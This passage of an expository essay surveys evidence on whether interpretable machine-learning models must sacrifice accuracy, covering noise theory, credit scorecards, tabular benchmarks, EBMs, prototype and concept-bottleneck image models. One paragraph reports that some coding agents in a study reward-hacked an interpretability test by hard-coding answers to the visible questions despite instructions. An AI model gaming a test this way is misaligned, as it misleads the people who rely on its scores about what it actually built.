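$$L(f) - \hat L(f) \le \frac{2}{3n}\log\frac{N}{\alpha} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{N}{\alpha}},$$

where the left side is how much worse the model does on new cases than on the training data. With a million such models, 500 training cases and $\alpha = 0.05$, the limit is about 6 points when $\sigma^2$ is 0.02 and about 14 points when it is 0.21.

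A higher limit doesn't prove that the difference itself grows, so the experiments are stronger evidence that it does. Semenova and colleagues added label noise to four real data sets and trained decision trees with CART. As the noise increased, the trees' accuracy on held-out cases fell further below their accuracy on the training data.

The third step is that an analyst who sees this in cross-validation will normally move to a simpler class of models. In the same experiments, cross-validation selected shallower trees as the noise increased, and the best number of trees for boosting fell.

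Finally, good models make up a larger share of a simpler class. With ten yes/no questions to choose from, and repeats allowed, there are 40 complete decision trees of depth one, 16,000 of depth two and 2.56 billion of depth three. Deeper classes contain more good trees too, but the number of bad ones grows faster. Semenova and colleagues prove this for trees, assuming that every leaf of a good tree gets clearly more cases right than wrong and that some of the questions are too uninformative to produce a good tree by themselves. They also calculated this share, or a closely related measure, for trees or linear models on 19 data sets, and it fell as the models became more complex.

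That result doesn't show that the simpler class is accurate enough, because the Rashomon set is defined relative to the best model in its own class. For example, a class that contains only "always yes" and "always no" is useless, yet its ratio is at least one half. The analyst's cross-validation in the third step tests whether the simpler class is accurate enough. The theory can explain why simple models so often pass that test, but an analyst still has to run it.

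Semenova and colleagues also tested the connection between noise and the Rashomon set directly. They flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 data sets, 25 times at each noise level, and listed every near-best tree of depth four. On average, the number of these trees grew with the noise. The trees' predictions also became more varied on most of the data sets, though not on FICO's, perhaps because it was already so noisy. The researchers acknowledge that experiments support this connection more than theorems do, but they prove that adding noise to the inputs raises the Rashomon ratio for ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients.

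*Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, by Boner, Chen and colleagues, addresses the remaining question of how simple a model can get at a given level of noise. It mentions decision trees with four to ten leaves that match black-box models on eight recidivism and credit data sets.

### The Fat Scorecard

Fair Isaac saw this effect in its own data long before anyone had a theory of it. In his comment on Breiman's essay, Hoadley described his search for a better credit score. He had 36 characteristics of each customer and found that every model using between 27 and 36 of them did equally well on the test sample. He kept the smallest, a generalized additive model with 162 weights that he came to call the Fat Scorecard.

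Hoadley was sure he was missing interactions between the characteristics, so he tried adding adjustments for various groups of customers, but none helped. A colleague had earlier trained a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data, and the scorecard slightly beat that too. Hoadley suspected some characteristics were standing in for the missing interactions. This is plausible, since Fair Isaac's characteristics were often elaborate summaries, such as the number of times in six months that a customer had been more than two months behind. He added, "I cannot claim that this would work for every data set."

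Breiman replied that developments elsewhere made Fair Isaac's method look like an exception. He also thought that accuracy came first in credit rating and that interpretability "can be finessed". He gave the example of a money manager who picked stocks with large neural networks, fitted binary trees to the networks' inputs and outputs, and showed the trees to clients, which the manager said kept them happy.

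Rudin holds that Breiman was wrong here and that Hoadley's finding is the norm, but one company's data can't settle that. One detail in Hoadley's account also counts a little against Rudin. A typical scorecard at Fair Isaac used about 15 characteristics, and the Fat Scorecard beat a thinner, more traditional one on all four test samples, three of which came from later years. So even on a noisy problem where the neural network had no advantage, the shorter of two readable models was less accurate.

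### Recognising a chair

Rudin's 2025 essay states the theory in its strongest form, that the Rashomon effect "nullifies" Breiman's Occam dilemma. She says this requires enough noise to produce the effect and a class of simple models that can represent the complex class well enough.

Rudin thinks machine learning is really two fields that never got separate names. In one, the input determines the answer, as when the task is to tell whether a photograph contains a chair. She grants that enormously complex neural networks dominate on these problems. In the other field, two people with identical records can have different outcomes, and she writes that neural networks have made no noticeable progress on many of these problems "because they can't". She repeated the argument in a keynote this year, which INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026) summarises as "noise induces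 simplicity".

The division is useful, but it doesn't match the one between tables and images. INFORMS, a professional society for operations research and analytics, also reports on Rudin's work with a black-box model that predicts breast cancer years ahead from mammograms. The input is an image and the outcome is uncertain, and her team's much simpler model did nearly as well. A problem can also have many good models without much noise. Rudin and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with hardly any noise. They say almost any method does well on it because the classes lie far apart. That may be too generous, since a CART tree made nearly three times as many errors as a forest on the similar digits in Breiman's table.

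How noisy a problem is depends partly on what people have measured. Predictions of reoffending would be less noisy if the records showed who was about to find work, and a complex model might then have more patterns to find. Conversely, recognizing a chair becomes noisier when the photograph is badly blurred.

Rudin also counts language among the problems without noise, which seems doubtful. Language models learn to predict the next word of a text, and usually several words could come next. The outcome is therefore noisy by her own definition, yet huge neural networks predict it best, probably because the predictable part of language is very complicated and there is enough text to learn it from. Parity is a simpler example. If 30% of its answers are flipped at random, a perfect model appears to be wrong 30% of the time, while a tree limited to nine tests is still wrong 50% of the time. The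 noise reduces the gap from 50 points to 20, but no tree that small does better than guessing.

The Rashomon set can be extremely small when a complicated function generates the labels without noise. Rudin and colleagues point out that this applies to anyone who tries to imitate an existing black box with a simple model, because the black box's outputs contain no noise. As with Rao's complexity gap, failing to copy the black box doesn't show that the original, noisy problem lacks a simple solution.

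### Simple models that nobody can read

"Simple" in this theory means belonging to a smaller class of functions, and a model that is simple in this sense isn't necessarily readable. Rudin explains the argument with polynomials, where a lower degree counts as simpler. With twenty inputs, a general polynomial of degree five has 53,130 coefficients and one of degree three has 1,771, and nobody could follow either. Similarly, an analyst who responds to noise by cutting a boosted model from 300 trees to 100 has done what the third step predicts, but still has a black box. The theory helps transparency only if the simple class consists of models that people can follow, such as short rule lists or additive models with few inputs.

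A readable model isn't necessarily the only right one. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026) describes a neural network that identifies phases of matter in data from a quantum simulator. Increasing the penalty on complexity removed the network's more complicated branches and left its accuracy essentially unchanged. The researchers could then work out which measurements the remaining branches used, but they warn that other measurements would often have detected the same phase transition.

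## What do head-to-head tests on tabular data show?

In most published tests on tabular data, the best interpretable models predict about as well as boosted trees and ordinary neural networks. Newer foundation models for tables may now predict better than interpretable models, at least on small datasets.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven GAMs with seven commonly used machine learning models on twenty datasets. They tuned the models extensively and used cross-validation, which took 68,500 model runs. They also looked at the curves the GAMs drew, to judge whether a person could read them. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" for tabular data. This counts against the idea that only black boxes can be highly accurate, but even without a strict trade-off, black boxes could still be slightly better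 on average, or much better on a few datasets. They first released the study in September 2024, so the black boxes they tested were the ones in common use then.

A systematic review, *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), pooled papers that tested both types of model on real tabular data. It found no statistically significant average difference between them on any of the three most common performance measures. However, the papers described their data and models very unevenly, and comparisons of generalised additive models with newer types of neural network were lacking.

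### How an explainable boosting machine works

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a modern GAM that Microsoft researchers developed, is the most accurate interpretable model in many of these tests. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared nine interpretable methods on 137 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, performed best. On 79 classification datasets, no method was consistently best.

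To a GAM's usual curves, an EBM adds a surface for some pairs of inputs:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $g$ converts the predicted outcome to a scale on which effects add up. For a yes/no outcome, this is usually the logarithm of the odds. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how the program fits the curves. It fits a shallow decision tree to the model's current errors using a single input, such as age, and adds this small correction to the age curve. It then does the same for each of the other inputs and cycles through them all repeatedly. Because each tree uses only one input, all the trees for age add up to a single curve. The program also detects pairs of inputs that matter jointly and fits a surface to each pair. Finally, it repeats the process on different subsamples of the data and averages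 the results.

Ordinary boosted trees also correct their errors step by step, but each tree can use several inputs in turn, so a prediction can depend on a combination of many inputs. Comparing an EBM with boosted trees therefore roughly tests how much combinations of three or more inputs matter.

Liyanage and Thayasivam reprint a comparison from the documentation of InterpretML, the software package that includes the EBM. The comparison uses AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

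| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Credit card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The EBM matched XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, on two datasets and beat it on the third, which covered heart disease. The heart disease result is somewhat suspect because XGBoost also did worse there than plain logistic regression, which suggests that its settings didn't suit such a small dataset. When Liyanage and Thayasivam ran the EBM on the heart data, it scored 0.887, below the documentation's figure for logistic regression.

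### A test that can show equality

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used a test that can show that two models are equally good. Finding no significant difference between the models doesn't show this, because a small or careless study would usually find none even if one existed.

Their data came from a national health survey that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs by telephone. The task was to identify which of 442,067 respondents had ever been told that they had had a heart attack. About 5.7% had. They trained ten models on five random splits of the data and measured AUROC on the held-out people. Six of the models show the pattern:

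| Model | All 39 inputs | Without two leaky inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | 0.8930 | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.8933 | 0.8440 |
| TabPFN v2 (foundation model) | 0.8905 | 0.8395 |

In the second column, the EBM is 0.0009 behind CatBoost and 0.0010 behind TabICL. Given a thousand pairs of people, each pairing someone who has had a heart attack with someone who hasn't, TabICL would put about one more pair in the right order than the EBM would.

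Before fitting any models, the researchers decided that a difference in AUROC below 0.005 would not matter. They then tested for equivalence by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for $d$, the EBM's AUROC minus a rival's, lay entirely between −0.005 and 0.005. If it does, they can reject both $d \le -0.005$ and $d \ge 0.005$, and the true difference is probably within the margin. The EBM passed this test against eight of its nine rivals. The exception was TabPFN v2, which the EBM beat by 0.0042, with an interval from 0.0031 to 0.0053 that extends above the margin. TabPFN v2 worked from samples of 10,000 people at a time, while TabICL had all 265,240 people in the training set, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute TabPFN's lower score to the sampling.

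This is careful work, but one would expect the models to perform about equally on this problem. Heart attacks depend on many things a telephone survey can't measure, and even logistic regression came within 0.0025 of the EBM, so the data had little complicated structure for any model to capture. The task was also to recognise past heart attacks among survivors rather than to predict future ones.

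The table shows that the choice of inputs affected AUROC much more than the choice of model. Earlier studies of this survey report AUROCs of around 0.89, and all ten models matched that figure when given every input. Two of those inputs, an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, are often consequences of heart trouble that doctors have already found, a problem called target leakage. Removing them lowered every model's AUROC by about 0.05, roughly eleven times the remaining gap between the best and worst models.

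### Foundation models for tables

TabPFN and TabICL are tabular foundation models, a newer class of opaque model. Each is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, trained in advance on a huge number of tables, which in TabPFN's case were synthetic. The user gives the model the labelled and unlabelled rows of a new table, and it predicts the missing labels without retraining. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) reports that the original TabPFN could handle 1,000 rows, while version 2.5 can handle 50,000 and matches the accuracy of combinations of models tuned for four hours.

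In theory, these models should do well on small tables, because training on other tables can give them inductive biases that help a flexible model when data are scarce.

The best evidence for this comes from a benchmark that ran sixteen models, the EBM among them, on 51 datasets. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, found that boosted trees were still strong and that ordinary neural networks had caught up with them, given enough computing time. On the 33 datasets with at most 10,000 training rows and 500 inputs, TabPFN v2 beat its rivals by a large margin. (Two of the researchers had also helped to develop TabPFN v2, as they disclose.)

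Their main measure is the Elo rating used in chess. A 400-point lead means a model is expected to win ten comparisons for every one it loses. Elo shows how often a model wins but not by how much. A model that beat the EBM by 0.001 on every dataset would get the same rating as one that beat it by 0.1.

If EBMs only tie with boosted trees, any lead a foundation model has over boosted trees is roughly its lead over EBMs too, so a gap has probably reopened on small tables. A lead of two or three percentage points would matter in medicine, for instance, while the 0.001 lead on the heart attack data would not. That dataset had far more than 10,000 rows, which fits the idea that advance training helps most when data are scarce.

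Two other studies found a trade-off directly. Fabian Obster, of the German armed forces' university in Munich, compared algorithms on bicycle traffic data from four cities and found a significant negative correlation between interpretability and predictive performance. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen existing models on 65 regression datasets and described a clear trade-off. TabPFN predicted best but was hard to interpret, while the easiest models to interpret, such as linear regression, predicted much worse. The researchers ran every model with its default settings and cut every dataset to at most 1,000 rows, a size at which TabPFN would be expected to do well.

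Foundation models can also become partly transparent. Miftachov and colleagues replaced the last stage of TabICL with one that computes each prediction as a weighted average of the known outcomes:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, y_i$$

A doctor could see, for example, that a prediction of high risk rested mostly on ten earlier patients, and look up their records. On 55 datasets this version performed about as well as existing foundation models. But the weights depend on how similar two patients are, which the network calculates by turning each patient into a list of numbers. Nobody can read those numbers, so the doctor can't tell why those ten patients counted most.

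Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* by examining the internal workings of existing models. Across 49 datasets, version 2 of TabICL was right 86.4% of the time, and a very simple rule applied to its internal representations was right 85.4% of the time. The rule averages the representations of the known cases in each class, then assigns a new case to the class with the nearest average. The last step of the computation can therefore be simple, and most of the difficulty is in the representation. For TabPFN v2, the best simple rule they found was five percentage points less accurate than the full model.

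Transparent models can also be trained in advance. Miftachov and colleagues mention GAMformer, a foundation model that produces the curves of a GAM for a new table in a single pass. If models like this caught up with TabPFN, that would show that the gap on small tables came from advance training, not opacity.

### Choosing the rivals

The trade-off can look large or small depending on which models a study compares. Which opaque model performs best depends on how much effort the testers put in. In TabArena, CatBoost came first when each model used its single best settings. When Erickson and colleagues instead averaged the predictions of many differently tuned copies of each model, the top three places went to other models, all of which would have ranked below CatBoost without averaging. A combination of all the models did better still. An interpretable model that ties with a single well-tuned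 opaque model may therefore lose to a large combination of models.

The interpretable model in these comparisons has often been a tree built by CART, the greedy method in Breiman's table, which picks whichever question helps most immediately. Suppose the outcome is "yes" when exactly one of two conditions, A and B, holds, and each holds half the time, independently of the other. A third input, C, agrees with the outcome 60% of the time. A tree that asks about A and then B is always right, but CART starts with C because neither A nor B helps on its own. If it can ask only two questions about each case, it stays at 60% accuracy, because neither A nor B helps after C.

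Optimal tree methods avoid this trap. GOSDT, the best known of them, looks for the tree with the lowest value of

$$\text{error rate} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves},$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of a leaf. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra leaf must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. The program can't try every tree, so it calculates a limit on how good any completion of a partial tree could be, and discards the partial tree if this limit is worse than the best tree found so far. It works on yes/no inputs, so somebody first has to turn a number such as age into questions such as "under 25?".

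This search seems to reduce the size of trees more than it improves their accuracy. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, greedy and optimal trees were both among the methods that showed no stable ranking on the classification datasets. Better trees alone probably wouldn't close a gap as wide as the nine points on the letters dataset in Breiman's table. Improvements in GAMs may be the bigger change since 2001.

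The best solution in a narrow class can also do worse than a good solution in a wider one. In *CODING LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) tested twelve interpretable methods on eight datasets that Kruschel's team had used. SLIPPER, a greedy method from 1999 that adds up weighted rules, came first, and CORELS, which finds the optimal rule list from a fixed set of conditions, came second.

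### AI agents that build interpretable models

Building an accurate interpretable model usually takes a lot of skilled work, and AI agents can now do some of it. Singh and colleagues asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to invent new kinds of interpretable model. Each agent edited a program that defined a model, ran it on the 65 datasets, read its scores for accuracy and interpretability, and then tried another idea. Nine runs produced 467 working models.

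Accuracy was easy to measure, but the loop also needed an automatic measure of interpretability. Singh and colleagues had each model print a description of itself, such as an equation or a table. A language model read only this text and answered questions about the original model's behaviour, such as its prediction for a given input or an input that would produce a given output. The score is the share of correct answers. The agents could see 43 of these tests while they worked, and the researchers held back another 157.

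To measure accuracy, the researchers ranked all 483 models, old and new, on each dataset and divided each model's average rank by 483, so lower scores are better.

| Model | Average rank | Share of held-back questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear regression | 0.60–0.82 | 0.69 |
| HingeEBM, built by Claude Code | 0.19 | 0.71 |

The range in the second row covers the most interpretable existing models as a group. HingeEBM ranks almost as high as TabPFN and, by this measure, is about as easy to interpret as linear regression. In a check of one run on 16 new datasets, the agent-built models again offered the best combinations of accuracy and interpretability.

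Some of the agents cheated, although the prompt had told them not to. Their models did well on the 43 visible tests and much worse on the others, and when the researchers read the printed descriptions, they found that many just gave answers to the visible questions. This is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The worst cases came from Codex at its highest effort setting.

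A less obvious problem is that HingeEBM's printed equation is closer to an explanation of the model than to the model itself. The equation gives each input a single slope, while the predictions come from a more detailed formula. The language model's answers had to match the fitted model within a tolerance, so the equation can't be badly wrong on the synthetic data behind the questions. But nobody tested how well it describes the model on the 65 real datasets used to rank HingeEBM's accuracy.

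Kumar and colleagues took a more conservative approach with CLIPPER, which keeps the outer procedure of SLIPPER but has a language model write the rules. In each round, the language model sees up to 100 examples and writes one rule as a short piece of code. The program then checks the rule on all the training data. If the positive cases that the rule covers have total weight $p$ and the negative ones have total weight $q$, the rule gets the weight

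$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{q},$$

apart from a small correction that avoids division by zero. If $p = 0.30$ and $q = 0.10$, then $\alpha$ is about 0.55. The program next multiplies the weights of the covered positives by $e^{-\alpha}$ and those of the covered negatives by $e^{\alpha}$, which brings both totals to about 0.17. The same rule would now be useless, so the next one has to find something new. The finished model adds up the weights of the rules that apply to a case, and it needs no language model to make predictions.

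With a tool that let the language model check its ideas against the full training set, the average error on seven of the datasets was:

| Training cases | CLIPPER, % wrong | SLIPPER, % wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.8 | 26.2 |
| 250 | 23.2 | 23.9 |
| 600 | 22.8 | 22.4 |
| 1,200 | 22.4 | 22.0 |
| 2,000 | 22.2 | 21.3 |

CLIPPER beat SLIPPER when there was little data but lost to it when there was more. Another version of CLIPPER, which also gave the language model the best single condition for each input, beat SLIPPER at eight of the nine data sizes tested, losing only at 2,000. The models typically had about 5 to 14 rules.

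The advantage on small samples seems to come partly from background knowledge. For example, a language model has already learned in training that income tends to rise with education. Replacing all the names in the data with meaningless codes raised CLIPPER's error at 250 cases from 22.7% to 23.8% across the eight datasets. Some of that knowledge could be memory of these well-known public datasets, although CLIPPER also beat SLIPPER on texts whose labels appeared after the language model's training ended.

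A CLIPPER run cost about $0.04 with a small Google model, while general-purpose coding agents with larger models cost between $0.39 and $1.02 a run. The best of these agents had errors of about 23% at 250 cases, against 23.5% for CLIPPER on the same three samples. The comparison shows that interpretable models have become cheap to build, but it doesn't show how close they come to the best opaque models, because it leaves out boosted trees and foundation models. Even so, an organisation that says it lacked the staff to try an interpretable model now has a weaker excuse.

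### Does anyone agree on what is interpretable?

The EBM ties with boosted trees most often, but its transparency is open to question. A language model reading an EBM's printed description answered only 49% of Singh and colleagues' held-back questions correctly, far fewer than for linear regression. The description grows with the data, and an EBM for the heart attack survey has 37 curves plus surfaces for pairs of variables. A person looking at the graphs might do better than a language model reading a table of numbers, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well their score reflects what people understand.

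Other studies assess interpretability differently. Kruschel and colleagues looked at the graphs themselves. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses structural proxies such as the size of a tree, and warns that nobody can compare interpretability objectively across different types of model. It counts $k$ nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar past cases, as interpretable. If that is right, the modified foundation model of Miftachov and colleagues is arguably partly interpretable too. Bell and co-authors did show models for public policy to people, but most of the comparisons behind the claim that there is no trade-off involved no human readers.

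### Which datasets?

The choice of datasets affects the result at least as much. Erickson and colleagues manually reviewed 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They removed duplicates, tiny datasets, tables derived from images, data generated by a formula, and data for which a random split into training and test cases made no sense. Of the 196 datasets in a widely used 2023 benchmark, only 13 met their standards. They also found that benchmarks used the same name for different versions of a dataset, sometimes with a different outcome to predict, so scores from two papers often weren't comparable.

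Cleaning data can also introduce bias. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* excluded datasets with many missing values because most interpretable methods can't handle them directly. But real records often have many missing values. In the heart attack survey, keeping only complete responses would have discarded 42.9% of respondents.

The eight datasets that Kumar and colleagues borrowed include ones on reoffending, strokes, loan repayment and customers leaving a telephone company. These are mostly outcomes that nobody can predict perfectly, and even the best rule learners were wrong more than a fifth of the time on average. The theory of noise predicts near-ties on problems like these, so tests that use them will tend to show no trade-off. The results would apply to a new problem only if it were noisy in the same way.

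### Accuracy in use

A benchmark tests every model on the same fixed table and counts its errors. Organisations that use models often need to compare a model they could build with a product they already have. Rudin's comparison, in which the three-rule CORELS list tied with COMPAS, is of this kind, and a court deciding whether to keep paying for COMPAS would find it more useful than a benchmark. However, CORELS learned its rules from Broward County's own records, which may have given it an advantage there. The tie also doesn't show whether boosted trees fitted to the same records would have beaten CORELS. The small trees that matched black-box models on recidivism and credit data are better evidence on that point.

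People who work with real data can also change it. Erickson and colleagues did no feature engineering, which means constructing better inputs from the raw data, for TabArena. They list this as a limitation and note that feature engineering could change the ranking. Rudin thinks the main advantage of readable models lies in this kind of work on the data. In her New York project, which ranked manholes by their risk of fires and explosions, readable models exposed errors in the records. The leak in the heart attack survey is the same sort of error. An EBM with the angina diagnosis as an input would show a separate curve for it, and a cardiologist might ask why a screening tool needed it.

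Being able to read a model doesn't always lead to a better fix. At the threshold Bin Tareaf and colleagues chose, the EBM found 89.0% of men's past heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's, and XGBoost had almost the same gap. The researchers could see that sex affected the EBM's score partly through interactions with age, general health and smoking. They reduced the gap to about one percentage point by editing those terms and adjusting the baseline for each sex. But using a different threshold for each sex did the same for XGBoost, without requiring them to understand how the model worked.

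## Do image-recognition systems have to be opaque?

The accurate image-recognition systems that researchers call interpretable still contain a deep neural network that nobody can read. Only the last part of the computation is readable. The measured loss of accuracy from making it readable ranges from none to almost total, and depends mostly on how strictly the design keeps hidden information out of that part.

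Images are harder than tables because a single input has no meaning on its own. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and the number at a given position may describe a bird's wing in one photograph and the sky in the next. A generalized additive model would need a curve for each number, and moving the bird slightly to the left would change almost every input. Something first has to turn the pixels into useful features. The right label is also usually certain for images, so noise doesn't narrow the accuracy gap between models as it often does for tables.

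Deep networks beat other image-recognition methods by wide margins. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, the winning network's five guesses missed the right label for about 15% of photographs, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Early readable designs, such as 2009 systems that identified animals from named attributes, also fell behind. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues say in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) that this led people to perceive a trade-off between accuracy and transparency.

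### This looks like that

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of stored ones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known example, ProtoPNet, with some funding from the US Defense Department. They tested it on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that has become the standard benchmark for readable image models. ProtoPNet classifies a bird in four steps:

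1. An ordinary convolutional network turns the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid. Each cell holds a list of 128 to 512 numbers describing roughly one patch of the photograph.
2. The program compares every cell with 2,000 prototypes, ten per species. Each prototype is the list of numbers for a patch of a training photograph, such as a sparrow's head.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the similarity of the best-matching cell.
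4. It adds up the similarities, with weights, to give each species a score, and picks the highest.

If $d$ is the distance between two lists of numbers, their similarity is

$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, for instance, a squared distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. In one of the paper's examples, a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.5 for its head and 4.4 for its wing, and a reader can look at both patches next to the stored ones.

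Training minimises

$$\text{CrsEnt} + \lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep}.$$

CrsEnt (cross-entropy) penalises wrong answers. Clst is the average squared distance from each photograph's closest patch to a prototype of its own species, so reducing it pulls patches towards those prototypes. Sep is minus the same distance, measured to other species' prototypes, so reducing it pushes patches away from them. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest real patch from a photograph of that species, so that people can see it. Finally, it refits the weights, shrinking those that connect a prototype to other species.

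| Underlying network | Ordinary version, % right | Prototype version, % right |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 74.6 | 76.1 |
| VGG19 | 75.1 | 78.0 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3 | 79.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5 | 78.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2 | 80.1 |

The prototype version was 0.8 percentage points less accurate on average and 3.5 points less accurate at worst. Adding the scores of three prototype networks raised accuracy on cropped photographs to 84.8%, about the same as some of the best systems of the time. But the combined model gives a person up to thirty prototypes per species to look through.

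A recent successor, *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026), appears to lose no accuracy. It gives each species five detectors, makes all the detectors compete for every location in the image, and fixes in advance the pattern of responses that counts as each species. OPAL got 85.6% of CUB right, against 84.2% for the ordinary network it was built on, and it matched or beat its ordinary counterpart in 39 of 45 comparisons. But the ordinary networks may have been poorly tuned. In one family, the smallest got 84.2% on CUB and the two larger ones only 81.7% and 82.1%, whereas larger networks normally do at least as well.

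### Does the matching patch explain the match?

Two patches' lists of numbers may be close because of colour, texture or something no person would notice, and looking at the patches doesn't reveal which. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) shows a prototype that mixed up a bird's head with its wing. It also compares networks by purity, a measure of how consistently a prototype picks out the same part of the bird. ProtoPool, a later prototype network, was more accurate than ProtoPNet (85.5% against 79.2%) but had lower purity (0.35 against 0.44). One remedy is to split the mixed prototypes, which raised the purity of ten of them in another network from 0.84 to 0.90 without reducing accuracy.

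A more serious problem is that the evidence may not come from the patch at all. Many image networks are now transformers, in which each patch's list of numbers takes in information from all the other patches. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested how much this matters by running each region an explanation pointed to through the network by itself. Accuracy on CUB fell from 82.9% to 42.6% for a transformer version of ProtoPNet, and from 82.5% to 0.7% for a newer design called ProtoViT. When they painted over a region instead, the ProtoPNet version still gave it about 84% of its original credit.

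Testing ProtoViT's regions in isolation is harsh, since they cover only 16% of the image on average and a birdwatcher might also fail to name a species from a few small patches. But even with larger regions and some retraining, ProtoViT reached only 44.8%. Convolutional networks may have the same problem. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, note that a single feature in a standard convolutional network can depend on most or all of the image.

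Tomczyk and colleagues also built a network that can't borrow evidence in this way. It divides the object into six parts and runs each part through a transformer separately. Two parts can share information only in a separate term for that pair. The network compares each part and pair with learned prototypes and adds up the results, so every term in the sum depends only on the pixels that the explanation names. They compared it with an ordinary classifier built on the same transformer, and with a version of their own design that lets all the parts share information:

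| Benchmark | Ordinary classifier, % right | Parts share information, % right | Parts isolated, % right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (200 species) | 92.1 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Aircraft (100 variants) | 93.3 | 94.6 | 91.5 |
| Cars (196 models) | 95.1 | 95.0 | 93.3 |

This is probably the best available estimate of how much accuracy is lost when a system must give faithful explanations by parts. The loss was 0.2 points on birds and 1.8 on aircraft and cars, or up to 3.1 compared with the version that shares information. The explanations also became much more reliable. The correlation between the importance assigned to a part and the effect of removing it was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the older designs.

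### Naming the concepts first

A concept bottleneck model uses named concepts instead of patches. One network scores the image for each concept, such as "black wings", and a simpler function predicts the label from those scores alone. Koh and colleagues used 112 attributes to classify birds and ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs, to grade arthritis in knee x-rays. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur, they can correct that score, and the model recalculates the grade.

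Training needs images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ for the answer and $c_{ij}$ for each concept. Joint training minimises

$$\sum_i \Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big)\Big],$$

where $L_Y$ penalises wrong answers, $L_{C_j}$ penalises wrong concept scores, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. Independent training is stricter. It fits $g$ to the concept labels and $f$ to the true concepts, so that $f$ can't adapt to quirks in $g$'s scores.

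The ordinary network classified 82.5% of the bird images correctly, the joint model 80.1% and the independent model 76.0%. On knees, the concept models did at least as well as the ordinary network. Their typical error on a four-level scale was 0.418 (joint) and 0.435 (independent), compared with 0.441 for the ordinary network. Radiologists use those clinical signs to assign the grade, so the ten concepts contain most of what the model needs.

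*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer or standard concept models against an ordinary network of the same type, ResNet50. Three pass on graded scores or richer lists of numbers, and the other three pass on only a yes or no for each concept.

| Benchmark | Ordinary network, % right | Graded concepts, % right | Yes/no concepts, % right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 73 | 70–74 | 72–73 |
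| PartImageNet | 77 | 71–75 | 9–10 |
| Pascal-Part | 89 | 80–83 | 52–70 |

The tie on birds is less impressive than it looks, because the ordinary network here scored 19 points lower than the one Tomczyk and colleagues used.

Other methods discover their concepts automatically. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes one that matched or beat the ordinary network it learned from on all six datasets tested. But because nobody chose the concepts, people have to work out what each one means. Alshami and colleagues examined five other models of this kind and found that the image regions behind a single concept often had little in common.

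### Concept leakage

Concept leakage means that a concept's score carries information beyond the concept it is named after. Suppose crows and blackbirds both have black wings, and a network gives crows a score of 0.97 for "black wings" and blackbirds 0.91. Both scores round to "yes", which is correct, but $f$, which predicts the species from the scores, can use the difference to tell the birds apart. A person reading the scores would wrongly conclude that wing colour determined the prediction. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't make the model less accurate.

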